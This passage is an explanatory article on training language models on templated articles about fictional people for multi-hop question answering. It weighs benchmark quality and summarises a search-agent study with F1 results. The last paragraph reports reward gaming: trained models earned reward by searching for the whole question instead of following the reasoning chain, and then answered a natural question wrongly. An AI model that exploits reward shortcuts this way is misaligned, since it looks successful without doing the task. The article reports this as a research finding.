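The comparison templates are based on natural questions. Ho and colleagues took 17,456 comparison questions that crowdworkers had written for HotpotQA, replaced the names with labels such as "person", and used the results as a guide for writing their own templates. The inference questions, like the one about Lincoln's grandfather, require reasoning very close to what PhantomWiki and the family puzzles train, but they make up only 4% of the set.

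Shortcuts were also common. A model built for one-hop questions could solve about 80% of the set. Ho and colleagues put the questions it could solve in the training data and took the test questions from the rest.

SynthWorlds-RM, the real-name half of SynthWorlds, is not natural text either. The fifth set, CofCA, consists of questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue that people rewrote to remove familiar facts, so it is not independent of those three.

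HotpotQA and MuSiQue therefore deserve the most weight. HotpotQA has the more natural questions, but Ho and colleagues cite analyses that found many of them need only one hop, so a model may improve on it just by reading more carefully. MuSiQue is a better test of combining facts because its questions take two to four hops, but they were built by joining simpler questions, so their nested form resembles PhantomWiki's. Qwen3-0.6B improved by at least 56% on both, so the main finding doesn't depend on the templated tests. It would be stronger with a test of questions people asked because they wanted to know the answer.

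### Search agents trained in fictional worlds

Users usually ask questions without supplying the documents needed to answer them. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues, September 2026), a study by an overlapping team, trained models to find the documents themselves. The researchers put the articles about 1,000 fictional people into a search index. The model writes a query, receives three articles, and can search again before it answers. The roughly 55,000 training questions have up to seven hops.

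All four models they tried improved greatly on all six search benchmarks. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, went from 16.8 to 55.8 on HotpotQA. Some of this is probably just learning to use the search tool, because the study has no version trained on format alone. A comparison with natural training data is more informative, since both kinds of training teach the use of the tool. For that, Kabra and colleagues used 55,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. These are the F1 scores from one training run of each kind:

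| Test | 3B untrained | 3B fictional | 3B natural | 7B untrained | 7B fictional | 7B natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.1 | 61.5 | 65.9 | 44.2 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.3 | 56.0 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| MuSiQue | 21.9 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
| FRAMES | 12.6 | 27.6 | 21.3 | 16.2 | 34.9 | 30.7 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 17.7 | 35.9 | 37.6 | 23.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
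| SynthWorlds, invented names | 9.9 | 34.8 | 25.1 | 15.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |

Training on templated articles about fictional people gave the 3B version of Qwen2.5 98% of the improvement on MuSiQue that training on natural data did, and the 7B version 83%. On HotpotQA the shares were 83% and 60%, but there the natural training data came from HotpotQA itself.

Fictional training did better than natural training on FRAMES and on SynthWorlds with invented names. Kabra and colleagues think natural training encourages a model to rely on memorized facts, which help less on tests made from newer versions of Wikipedia. This explanation fits the result with invented names, but it fits the real-name version less well, because natural training kept a small lead there, within the margin of error, even though the data is from 2025. FRAMES has questions of up to 15 hops, while HotpotQA's have two, so practice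 with longer chains could also explain the FRAMES result.

The match between training and test questions mattered too. Adding questions such as "Who is older, the friend of the parent of Alice or the sister of Bob?" helped mainly with natural questions that ask for a comparison. Adding conditions such as "the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice" made the models worse at natural questions.

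The extra conditions created a shortcut, because a rare detail such as a date of birth often let a model find the right article by searching for the whole question. The model could then earn the reward without working through the chain. It used the same approach on natural questions, which seldom contain such details. When asked what song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte", a model trained this way searched for the entire question, tried several rewordings, and answered "Too Late for Goodbyes", which is one of Julian Lennon's own songs. A model trained without the extra conditions searched for the performer first, found Julian Lennon, and then found "Hey Jude".
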